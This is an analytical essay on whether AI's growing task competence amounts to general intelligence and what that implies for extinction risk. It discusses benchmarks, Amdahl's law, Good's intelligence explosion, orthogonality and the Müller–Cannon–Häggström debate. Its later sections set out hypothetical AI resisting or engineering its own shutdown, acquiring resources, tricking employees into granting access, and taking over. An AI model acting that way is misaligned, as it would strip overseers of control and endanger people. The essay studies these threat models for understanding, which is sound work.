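Deep Blue's engineers would have needed a different program to play draughts. Today a company trains one language model, and its customers use it to translate letters, check contracts, repair code and do things nobody at the company thought of. If each task needs its own program, the 201st takes about as much work to automate as the earlier ones did, whereas a single model may need only a few sentences of instructions to take on another task.

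The best general reason to believe that automated tasks are adding up to intelligence is that one system can do many of them and adding new ones takes little work, so the tasks probably share an underlying ability. However, a language model's training text contains examples of nearly every common task, so the model may instead have learned a long list of separate tasks. Testing it on problems that have no worked examples would help distinguish these explanations, because it should do better on them if it has a shared ability.

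### The record in mathematics

Famous open problems are the clearest test of whether AI can go beyond worked examples. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, had gone unproved for more than 160 years when AI helped to prove it in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions a version of the generalised hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It also mentions formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

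Later that month, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog. The problem dates from the late 1970s and concerns two similar formulas. For a table of four numbers, with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 table, both formulas have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products to add or subtract, but a shortcut gives the determinant in about 5,000 steps. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size, so it has no comparable shortcut. Both proofs come with versions for Lean.

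These results show that AI can do more than what people have already shown it how to do. They also differ from the toaster example, because nobody rearranged mathematics to make the problems easy.

Successful proofs don't show that a system is equally able at every kind of unfamiliar task, partly because proofs are unusually easy to check. A system can try thousands of approaches, discard those that fail and learn from the ones that work. A minister who wants to know whether a pension reform will still be popular in 20 years can't check thousands of attempts. We also can't learn from famous successes how often a system fails. Solving ten problems out of 12 would show far more reliability than solving ten out of 5,000, although even the lower rate would have been astonishing a few years ago.

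### The record in AI research

Step 4 of the argument is that AI research consists of intellectual tasks, so the share of it that machines do is especially important. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

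According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including messages and other documents, and grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated the tasks on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI does the work entirely alone). AI "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level request while people only supervise. Over 90 per cent of the work reached at least the level at which AI collaborates, but none reached level 5.

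Since the raters were Claude models too, small biases could matter. If they wrongly rated AI as leading one in ten of the tasks it did not lead, and made no other mistakes, a true share of about 18 per cent would appear as 26 per cent. The threshold may also explain part of the fast rise. If many tasks were just short of "leads" in February, a modest improvement would have moved them all across it.

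The index is also a list of known tasks, since it comes from records of work people had already planned. Epoch AI, the research group that devised the levels, points out that even a complete list of AI research tasks wouldn't show how well AI does each of them. The index also can't show what would happen if the AI had to decide what to work on next.

Other evidence suggests that people still make many of those decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions in which people used Claude for programming. In a typical session, the person made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it.

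The division may be shifting. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment in which Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgment 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. If the choices were independent, at 64 per cent it would match ten in a row only about once in 87 attempts. But research can still succeed when Claude chooses differently, and sometimes the researcher's choice is the worse one.

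Claude is already far ahead of people within a clearly defined experiment. An Anthropic report quoted on the link blog skybrian describes an exercise in making a piece of code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview managed about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Like Deep Blue's, this is a superhuman result on one part of the job, but the same model can also do many of the other parts.

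Outsiders have begun to check the company's account. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations, so although the estimate is more independent than the 26 per cent figure, it is hard for anyone else to examine.

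### The record on easy questions

Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested whether models that solve very hard problems also reliably solve easy ones. They collected 136 questions that are simple for people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote three close variants of each, for a total of 544 questions.

They kept a question only if at least one of several leading models had failed it during development and at least three of four people had answered it correctly without a computer. They then asked each of 18 models every question six times. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. On a stricter score, the chance of answering all four questions in a group correctly four times each (16 tries in all), the same models averaged 85.8 per cent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4.

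A single mistake lowers the stricter score sharply. If one of a model's 24 answers to a group of questions is wrong, four answers picked from the six for the affected question have a one in three chance of all being correct, so the whole group scores 33 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind on the stricter score.

Even so, the best models did better over repeated tries than their single-try scores might suggest. If a model had an independent 97 per cent chance of success on each try, it would get 16 right in a row only 61 per cent of the time. The real scores are higher because the mistakes cluster on a few questions, and the models answer most of the others correctly every time.

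Those clusters are in unexpected places. In one group of four questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. The models together gave 78 wrong answers out of 108 to that variant, and only 11 to the other three questions combined. Someone who had tested only those three would have counted the task as automated. In 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model failed as a student who had memorised the practice answers would, by giving the standard solution to a well-known puzzle or accepting a false premise although the wording had changed.

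About 73 per cent of the wrong answers were mistakes in seeing, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. More reasoning helped little with these. When Kelly and colleagues cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 per cent on visual ones.

The comparison with people is better evidence that models fail on different questions from people than that models are less reliable overall. People got 90.8 per cent of the original 136 questions right, below the best models' single-try scores on the full set. The selection of questions also favoured people, because the researchers had removed the ones people found hardest and chosen ones on which models were known to fail. Nobody asked a person the same question four times along with its variants, so there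 is no human figure to compare with the 85.8 per cent. For someone who wants to remove the human supervisor, unexpected failures can still matter more than frequent ones, because people don't know where to look for them.

### The record on long projects and paid work

Jobs consist of longer tasks than counting mugs. METR measures the length of such tasks by paying programmers to complete them and recording how long they take. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The newsletter Understanding AI puts the horizon at about two seconds for GPT-2 and about three hours for GPT-5, roughly 5,400 times as long.

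According to The Next Web, Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and the length of task that models can handle now doubles about every four months, down from about seven. By June 2026, when Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* came out, METR's results had reached 16 hours, nearly eight doublings in just over two years. Stronger models have appeared since then.

Horizons this long are hard to measure. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's January 2026 update included only 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, up from 14. If a model succeeded on about half of the 31, its real success rate on such work could easily be anywhere from a third to two thirds. METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon, which is always much shorter and is a better guide to how much work people can hand over without checking. Even with an 80 per cent chance of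 completing each task, a model would complete all five tasks in a project only about a third of the time, unless someone noticed and fixed the errors.

The tasks are mostly in software because success is easy to define there and an agent can test its own work. Agents can already work on software tasks for a long time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a run on the coding benchmark MirrorCode in which an AI worked for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 56 per cent of the benchmark's tasks.

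The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of paid work. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI took 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis, and asked human judges whether a client would accept the AI's work. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the projects, or about six. That score is more than a year old and came from much weaker agents, so it is weak evidence of what AI can do in December 2026. But models that scored well on academic tests at the time failed almost all of these projects, which shows that high scores across a list of subjects can be a poor predictor of success at whole jobs.

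### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Automating most of a job can speed up the whole job far less than it speeds up the automated part. Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and a machine makes 90 of them go 100 times faster. Those 90 hours shrink to 0.9, but the other ten are unchanged, so the job takes 10.9 hours and is about nine times faster. If the machine speeds up only 26 of the hours by the same factor, the job takes 74.26 hours and is about 1.35 times faster.

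Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If *p* is the share of the time that the machine affects and *s* is how many times faster it makes that share, the whole job becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

| Share of the job affected | Made 10 times faster | Made 100 times faster | Made instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.31 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
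| 99% | 9.17 | 50.3 | 100 |

If automated tasks run a hundred times faster, going from 90 to 99 per cent of the job automated adds far more to overall speed than automating the first 90 per cent did. This counts against the idea that every newly automated task narrows the gap by a similar amount. Progress may look modest until almost everything is automated and then accelerate sharply, or it may stay modest because one task that is hard to automate remains.

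The formula assumes that the shares are measured in hours, that the remaining work goes no faster and that automation adds no new work. Anthropic's 26 per cent doesn't fit these conditions, because it is a share of work that Claude led under supervision, and nobody has shown that this work became 100 times faster. The 1.35 therefore illustrates the arithmetic and doesn't estimate Anthropic's progress.

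Automating tasks can create new work, which reduces the gain. The Next Web reports that human review of code became a bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing so much of it. In the example with 90 automated hours, five extra hours of checking would reduce the gain from about 9.2 times to 6.3 times.

Help with the rest of the work has the opposite effect. If AI made 26 per cent of a company's work 100 times faster and another 64 per cent 1.6 times faster, and left 10 per cent unchanged, the work as a whole would go almost exactly twice as fast. METR's finding that Anthropic has roughly doubled its speed is therefore compatible with an AI that leads only a quarter of the work, although more staff or computing power could also have contributed.

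People also change what they do when part of a job takes much less effort. A researcher who can run 50 experiments with the effort one used to take may run all 50 instead of thinking hard about which to choose. Kwa, a METR researcher, has modelled the opposite case, in which coding and other work can't replace each other at all. If the other work originally took half the time, even instant coding could at most double output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with these assumptions, and the truth probably lies between the two cases.

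AI research needs computing power as well as labour, and experiments take time however quickly someone designs them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that staff would have to work about five times faster to double the overall pace of progress. It attributes to Anthropic a much more cautious estimate, which works out at about 40 times. In the simple formula, the first figure implies that labour accounts for about 62 per cent of the time, and the second implies about 51 per cent. A fairly small difference in labour's share of the time therefore produces an eightfold difference in how much faster staff would have to work.

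All of this assumes that people remain available to do whatever the machine can't. If they leave and the machine can't do one essential task, the job never gets finished, so there is no ninefold speedup.

### Telling generality from a growing list

The number of tasks that AI can do rises whether it is becoming more general or its developers are only adding tasks one by one. Testing it on tasks that nobody prepared it for can distinguish the two. Suppose two systems each go from 200 known tasks to 400 in a year, and testers have kept back 100 tasks that the developers never saw. If the first system's success rate on those 100 tasks rises from 15 to 17 per cent, its developers have mostly been adding individual tasks. If the second system's rate rises from 15 to 65 per cent, it has become more general.

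It also helps to look at how much effort each new task takes. A system that needs new training data, special software and a team of engineers every time is like Chollet's driverless car. A system is closer to the new employee if ordinary users can get it to do a new task by explaining what they want, and it improves when they correct it. Another easy test is to give a system close variants of a task it already does, as the results of Humanity's First Exam show.

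Testers should also give an AI system whole jobs, including the parts missing from task lists, such as noticing that the client has asked for the wrong thing. Epoch AI suggests regularly checking how well AI does the tasks in someone's actual job. One of its writers tried this by having the best agents do their own job. Such an experiment is subjective and covers only one job, but it is less likely to leave out the parts that benchmark designers avoid because they are hard to mark.

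By these standards, the inference in step 3 is much stronger than it was in 1997, though still not certain. One kind of system has progressed from common tasks to solving problems that no mathematician had been able to solve, which can't be explained as learning a list of tasks. The evidence is strongest for computer work with results that someone can check. It is weaker for work that depends on sight, on choosing what to do, or on results that take years to appear, and those tasks may delay everything else.

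A pocket calculator automates a few tasks, but adding more calculators wouldn't produce anything that could learn a new task. Stockfish automates a much harder task, playing chess, but it can't do or learn anything else. The language-model agent can do many tasks that its developers never listed, so its successes count towards general intelligence. But it also fails on simple variants of tasks, which shows that success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the next.

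## Working out what follows for extinction risk

A world in which machines could do every intellectual task might still be safe for people. The argument for extinction risk needs three more premises: that AI research by machines would carry AI well past the human level, that the resulting system would pursue goals that conflict with human survival, and that it would succeed even if people tried to stop it. The task definition helps support some of these premises but has no bearing on others.

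### Good's argument

In 1965 I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow and called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

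*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) recounts how later writers drew opposite conclusions from the idea of an intelligence explosion. Vernor Vinge warned in 1993 that it might lead to human extinction, while Ray Kurzweil looked forward to it and predicted it for 2045. An intelligence explosion is therefore not enough to establish a danger of extinction.

Good's first step works because he defines intelligence by tasks and specifies that the machine surpasses people at "all" of them. If "ultraintelligent" meant "scores higher than anyone on an IQ test", it wouldn't follow that the machine could design a computer chip. It also wouldn't follow if the machine surpassed people at 95 out of 100 kinds of intellectual task, since designing machines might be one of the other five.

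But the argument only describes what would happen after someone built an ultraintelligent machine. It can't show that anyone will build one, because the definition of such a machine already includes skill at designing machines. Leahy and colleagues start from a less capable system, defined as one that can do whatever a person can do on a computer. By this definition, the system could do AI research about as well as people, but there is no reason to expect it to do better.

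Good also thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong. Suppose the first machine designs one 20 per cent better than itself. If every later machine manages another 20 per cent, the 25th redesign is about 95 times as good as the original. But if each improvement is half as large as the one before (20 per cent, then 10, then 5), the machines never become 50 per cent better than the original.

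### Reasons to expect AI to pass the human level

*From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Tim Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, examines what might happen after AI reaches the level of a typical person. To count as superintelligent in the paper's sense, an AI would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and take perhaps a tenth of the time.

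They think AI is unlikely to stall near the human level, partly because digital systems have advantages that grow with computing power. Raising and educating a human researcher takes more than twenty years, and producing a second one takes just as long. Developers can copy a trained AI, including everything it has learned, onto as many computers as they have. The copies can work faster than people and share what they learn. So even if no single AI were a better researcher than a person, a company might be able to run millions of them.

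Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms let the same hardware do about three times as much work. Multiplying these figures gives 11.25, which they round down to 10. If that growth lasted for a decade, a company that can run one copy of an AI today could run ten billion, more than one for every person on Earth.

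Even if spending stopped growing, the other two trends would cut the cost of a given job by at least three quarters each year. A job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $244,000 after six years and less than $1,000 after ten.

More computing power doesn't guarantee a proportional gain in ability. If each step in ability needs ten times as much computing power as the last, tenfold growth in computing power each year produces one step a year, which is steady progress rather than an explosion.

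The growth could also speed itself up. If AI's ability doubled in 12 months, then in six, then in three, and so on, all the doublings together would take no more than 24 months, so the formula predicts infinite ability after two years. Real systems run into shortages and delays long before that, and the curve flattens into an S shape. Genewein and colleagues say nobody knows where this would happen for AI research.

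### Reasons to expect it to slow down

Genewein and colleagues list seven possible obstacles, including shortages of training data, money and energy. Experiments and chip factories would also limit even very fast researchers, just as the slow parts limit any job that machines only partly speed up.

Evaluation is a less obvious obstacle. Developers improve an AI by scoring its work, but people may be unable to score work better than their own. Genewein and colleagues also suggest that AI trained mainly on human concepts may be poor at inventing new ones.

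They suggest possible ways around each obstacle and leave open how much each one matters. They conclude that nobody can rule out continued acceleration. That is a good reason to prepare for it, but it is a far weaker claim than Good's "unquestionably".

Research also tends to get harder as people use up the easier ideas. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, cite an estimate that research productivity falls by 8 to 10 per cent a year across many fields. At that rate, research effort must double about every seven or eight years to keep progress at the same pace. Copying AI researchers could easily supply the extra thinking, but it would not supply the extra laboratories.

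Kording and Marinescu, an AI researcher and an economist, argue that more intelligence eventually stops helping if everything else stays the same. A better recipe gets more out of a bag of flour, but no recipe can make bread without flour. They express this with a standard economic formula:

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the economy's output, P is the physical contribution (from machines, buildings and manual work) and I is the contribution of intelligence. The weight τ determines how much the physical contribution matters, and ρ determines how easily one contribution can replace the other. In the main scenario, τ is 0.20 and ρ is −0.67. This value of ρ makes the two contributions complements, like flour and recipes. An alternative value of 0.25 makes them substitutes.

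The table shows what the formula gives when the physical contribution stays at 1 and intelligence grows.

| Contribution of intelligence | Output if complements (ρ = −0.67) | Output if substitutes (ρ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 8.6 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 10.4 | 487 |
| 1,000,000 | 11.0 | about 423,000 |

In the first case, output can never rise above about 11, even with infinite intelligence, while in the second it has no limit. The result therefore depends almost entirely on ρ, which nobody has measured directly. Kording and Marinescu took their value of ρ from research on how easily American factories can replace workers with equipment, and they chose the value of τ for illustration.

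The model gives a good reason to doubt that intelligence alone would produce unlimited growth. It is less reassuring about extinction, because it measures economic output, not the ability to win a conflict. AI could also help people build more factories and robots, so the physical contribution might not stay fixed. Kording and Marinescu also note that patents in computing and electronics have become more innovative since the 1980s, so returns may diminish less in the field that matters most to Good's argument.

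### Great intelligence with any goal

Even an enormously capable system is dangerous only if it does something harmful. According to Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else. The "more or less" allows for exceptions, such as a system whose final goal is to be as stupid as possible. If this is right, we can't count on a machine clever enough to outwit everyone also being wise enough to treat people well.

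The task definition makes the orthogonality thesis easy to accept because it doesn't mention final goals. If intelligence is skill at solving tasks, the meaning of the word doesn't rule out a brilliant planner devoted to making paperclips, Bostrom's famous example. If the definition also required wisdom, this planner wouldn't count as intelligent, but it would be just as good at getting paperclips.

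The thesis is only about what is possible, so we can't estimate the risk from it alone. We also need to know which goals developers are likely to give their systems, on purpose or by accident.

Steve Omohundro and Bostrom argued that many different final goals would lead to similar behaviour. Whatever a system's goal is, the system will usually be more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, gains resources and prevents people from changing that goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. If the argument is right, a system needn't have a hostile goal to come into conflict with people.

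Burden describes work by Nate Soares and colleagues on why an off switch may not solve the problem. Suppose a system gets 100 points for finishing its job. If it gets 10 points for being switched off, it has a reason to resist, and if it gets 150, it has a reason to alarm people until they press the button.

Making both worth 100 creates a different problem. A reckless plan with an even chance of earning 200 points or nothing is worth 100 on average. But if the system can get itself switched off whenever the plan fails, it earns either 200 or 100, for an average of 150, so it has a reason to gamble. These results apply to systems that maximise a fixed score. People don't obviously do this, and Burden considers it unclear whether advanced AI would.

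### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both premises are true when read charitably, but that the conclusion doesn't follow because "intelligence" means something different in each. The argument is like saying that banks are beside rivers, that Anna keeps her savings in a bank, and that her savings are therefore beside a river.

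They say that intelligence in the first premise means general intelligence, the kind people have but more of it. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given goal without judging the goal. They then test whether either meaning could work in both premises.

Müller and Cannon doubt that the orthogonality thesis holds if both premises are about general intelligence. Someone brought up to spend their life counting grains of sand could ask whether this was worthwhile, decide that it wasn't, and stop. People sometimes question and abandon their goals in this way, so a system that greatly exceeded people in every respect should be able to do so too.

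Müller and Cannon doubt that the system would escape human control if both premises are about instrumental intelligence. DeepMind's program AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any person and threatens nobody. It considers only moves on the board, which they call its frame. A chess computer would have to consider actions outside the frame of chess before it could seize electricity supplies or kill people to improve its results, as Omohundro imagined.

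Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They think that only something like the general could threaten humanity, and that it could also question its goals.

Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved Go program. In the standard story, it can work out that it could win by robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They find it arbitrary that the program apparently can't also work out that some things matter more than winning at Go.

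They consider two repairs. The first is to say that no goal is really better than any other, so the machine has nothing to discover. They reply that calling extinction a "risk" would then only express one's own preferences. The second is to say that the machine might know its goal is wrong but feel no motivation to change it. That claim would need its own defence and would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. They conclude that the argument has no sound version yet, but accept that purely instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

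### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises because it is hard to name any part of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal.

He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, and leaves open how often it would. But he expects it to change the goal only rarely. The machine needs a standard to compare two goals, and its present goal is that standard. A paperclip maximiser that considers protecting ecosystems instead will compare how many paperclips each choice leads to. If keeping its goal would produce a trillion and switching would produce a million, it will keep its goal.

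Häggström describes one case in which a paperclip-maximizing machine would change its final goal. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the machine adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. If it agrees, the other AI will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The machine agrees because that leads to more paperclips. All its reasoning is instrumental, even though it considers matters far beyond its factory and revises its final goal.

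In the case of AlphaGo+++, Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. Greater intelligence makes it harder to conclude that the Moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then a clever Go machine will conclude that nothing is better than winning. If "better" means something else, such as "causes less suffering", the machine may agree that sparing people is better and still pursue wins, just as a burglar may know that theft is illegal and still steal.

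This reply fails if three controversial claims in ethics are all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent system can discover them, and discovering them would make it act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it, but admits that his own case is partly circular because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal.

Someone who gives each of the three claims a 50 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give all three together a 12.5 per cent chance. Even if all three are true, people might not be safe. If objective morality required as much pleasure as possible, a machine that followed it might replace human beings with something that produced pleasure more efficiently. Bostrom has discussed that possibility and suggested keeping the Milky Way for people and using the rest of the accessible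 universe to produce pleasure.

Häggström seems to be right that the argument needs only one meaning of "intelligence". Under the task definition, bribing an opponent and writing a good essay on ethics are both intellectual tasks. A system could do both very well without adopting the essay's conclusions. So Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation doesn't defeat an argument that uses the task definition throughout.

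Their underlying question about reflection is harder to dismiss. Häggström's machine has one clear final goal and judges everything by it. Developers train a language model on huge numbers of examples rather than writing such a goal into it, and the model may end up with conflicting tendencies, as people do. Reflection could change these tendencies. Häggström thinks people revise their goals partly because they are confused about what they want, and a trained machine might be confused in the same way.

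This wouldn't necessarily make the machine safer, because its goals could also change for the worse. Häggström reports a suggestion from the researcher Stuart Armstrong that systems that reflect on their goals may eventually settle on one of a limited number of them. Developers would then have to find out which of those goals are good for people and start their systems close enough to one of the good ones. Researchers would need experiments, not a definition of intelligence, to find out whether real systems behave this way.

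### Solving tasks without goals of one's own

So far we have assumed a single system with a lasting goal. The task definition doesn't require one, since a system can solve tasks for somebody else and then stop. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that AI could reach superhuman levels as a collection of such services.

Drexler's main example is translation. An excellent translation system would need extensive knowledge of history, chemistry, sport and human motives, but its task ends with the sentence or book it is translating. Acquiring money or preventing people from switching it off would only take time away from that task. Drexler supports this with the orthogonality thesis itself, arguing that if any level of intelligence can go with any goal, it can go with a small goal that has a definite end.

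Even an intelligence explosion might not need a machine with goals of its own. Drexler imagines separate services that propose designs for AI systems, train them, test them and monitor the results. Each does a limited job, but together they keep improving the technology, including the services themselves. Good's argument would still apply, even though no machine would be trying to become more powerful.

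Limiting a machine's goal may not limit its behaviour. Burden retells Bostrom's example of a machine that has to make exactly one million paperclips and then shut down. It can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly. If each recount cuts the chance of a mistake by 90 per cent, another recount always helps a little, so the machine might take over the planet to keep counting. Telling it to stop at 99 per cent certainty, or after spending £100, would prevent this. Drexler's services have such limits because customers want their results without undue cost or delay.

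Drexler doesn't claim that his services would be completely safe. Criminals could use them, and someone could use them to build a dangerous agent. He thinks people would have little reason to build one, because the services could already provide everything an agent could. That prediction looks doubtful now that companies sell language-model agents that work through long projects by themselves. But most of these agents still work on tasks with a definite end, which Drexler's model allows.

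In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) separates three properties that people tend to combine in the word "intelligence": autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth), and intelligence in the narrow sense (competence at mental tasks). He thinks the greatest danger comes from systems with high levels of all three. Developers could instead build "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of them, such as a system that is brilliant at designing medicines but can't do anything else.

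The task definition of intelligence covers competence, and breadth if we include it, but not autonomy. We therefore need another premise to conclude that a system will act independently because it can do every intellectual task.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that good prediction can itself require steering. If so, the distinction between tools and agents is less clear, which is a strong objection to the hope that a very capable system could only ever answer questions. But the need to steer within a task doesn't show that a system will acquire goals that outlast the task. A doctor who orders a series of blood tests is also steering, and the steering ends with the diagnosis.

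### Intelligence and power

A system with a harmful goal also needs the ability to carry it out. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people worry too much about intelligence and too little about power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today are far more powerful than they were 10,000 years ago, but their brains are much the same. The difference comes from knowledge, tools and institutions.

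On this view, people can limit what an AI does by limiting what it can access. A company can give a program only the permissions it needs, keep records of its actions, and require a person to approve large payments. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would leave time to find and fix problems.

Human careers give this some support. Kording and Marinescu cite research in which the highest earners scored slightly lower on cognitive ability than people just below them in income. They also mention a study that followed children with IQs above 140. Many did well without being spectacularly successful, and its researchers had tested and rejected two future Nobel Prize winners because their scores were too low. These findings are weak evidence about superintelligence, however, because the differences between the people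 they compare are small relative to the gap between a person and a chimpanzee.

The main reply is that gaining access is itself an intellectual task. Stealing a password, persuading an official and earning money on the stock market are hard because one has to work out how to do them. A system far better than people at all intellectual tasks would also be far better at these.

AI already has some of the relevant skills. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet. The flaws would let someone with a limited account on a computer gain more control over it. The runs also drafted repairs, so this skill helps defenders as well as attackers.

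A system that is better than everyone at gaining access can still fail. Suppose it has a 2 per cent chance of tricking any one employee into giving it access, and a company has 100 employees. If the attempts are independent, it has about an 87 per cent chance of tricking at least one of them. If access requires two employees to agree, and the company divides its staff into 50 pairs, its chance of gaining access falls to about 2 per cent. Good institutions can therefore make a large difference, although a trick that worked on everybody would defeat both arrangements. Some obstacles, such as a well-made 128-bit key, may resist any amount of intelligence.

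A machine may be able to gain control without tricking anyone. Aguirre predicts that AGI will absorb power instead of giving it to its builders. A company that waits an hour for a manager to approve each decision may lose to one that lets an AI decide in a second, and armies face similar pressure. People could then hand over control one decision at a time. This is the hardest point for Narayanan and Kapoor to answer, because the institutions that are supposed to restrict access would be granting it.

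A system could control people without driving them extinct. A disaster that killed 99 per cent of humanity would leave about 80 million survivors. For everyone to die, the system would have to pursue that outcome or do something that made the whole planet uninhabitable for people. Leahy and colleagues expect the second, by analogy with species that humans wiped out without meaning to. But people also keep many weaker species alive, so the analogy shows how extinction could happen but not how likely it is.

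### What the definition supports

The table sets out how much of each step the task definition supports, and what evidence the rest requires.

| Step | Support from the definition | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can do all intellectual tasks can do AI research | Full, because research consists of such tasks | Whether anyone will build such AI |
| That research takes AI far past the human level | None | How fast computing power grows and research gets harder |
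| Great intelligence can go with a harmful final goal | Strong, because the definition doesn't mention final goals | Which goals training produces, and whether they survive reflection |
| The system pursues lasting goals of its own | None | How trained systems behave when nobody directs them |
| It gains enough power to overcome resistance | Partial, because gaining access is an intellectual task | Physical limits, security and how much control people hand over |
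| It uses that power in a way that kills everyone | None | What it would do with the planet, and whether people could survive it |

Reasoning about these steps goes wrong when somebody changes the definition partway through. If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, a superintelligent machine will achieve its goals almost by definition, so the step about power seems to need no evidence, but it becomes much harder to show that a machine is superintelligent. Excellent results in mathematics and programming wouldn't be enough, because the machine would also have to succeed against police forces, armies and rival machines. A sceptic who includes kindness in the definition makes the opposite mistake, since a highly capable machine without kindness might still be possible.

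A pocket calculator fails at the first step, because it can't do AI research. So does Stockfish, which is superhuman at chess but can't use that skill to gain power outside the game. The language-model agent already does a substantial share of the research at one leading company, under human supervision. Its user gives it a goal and decides what it can access, but an agent that can find flaws in software may be able to extend that access. How far it would extend it depends on its training and the security around it, which aren't part of the definition of intelligence.
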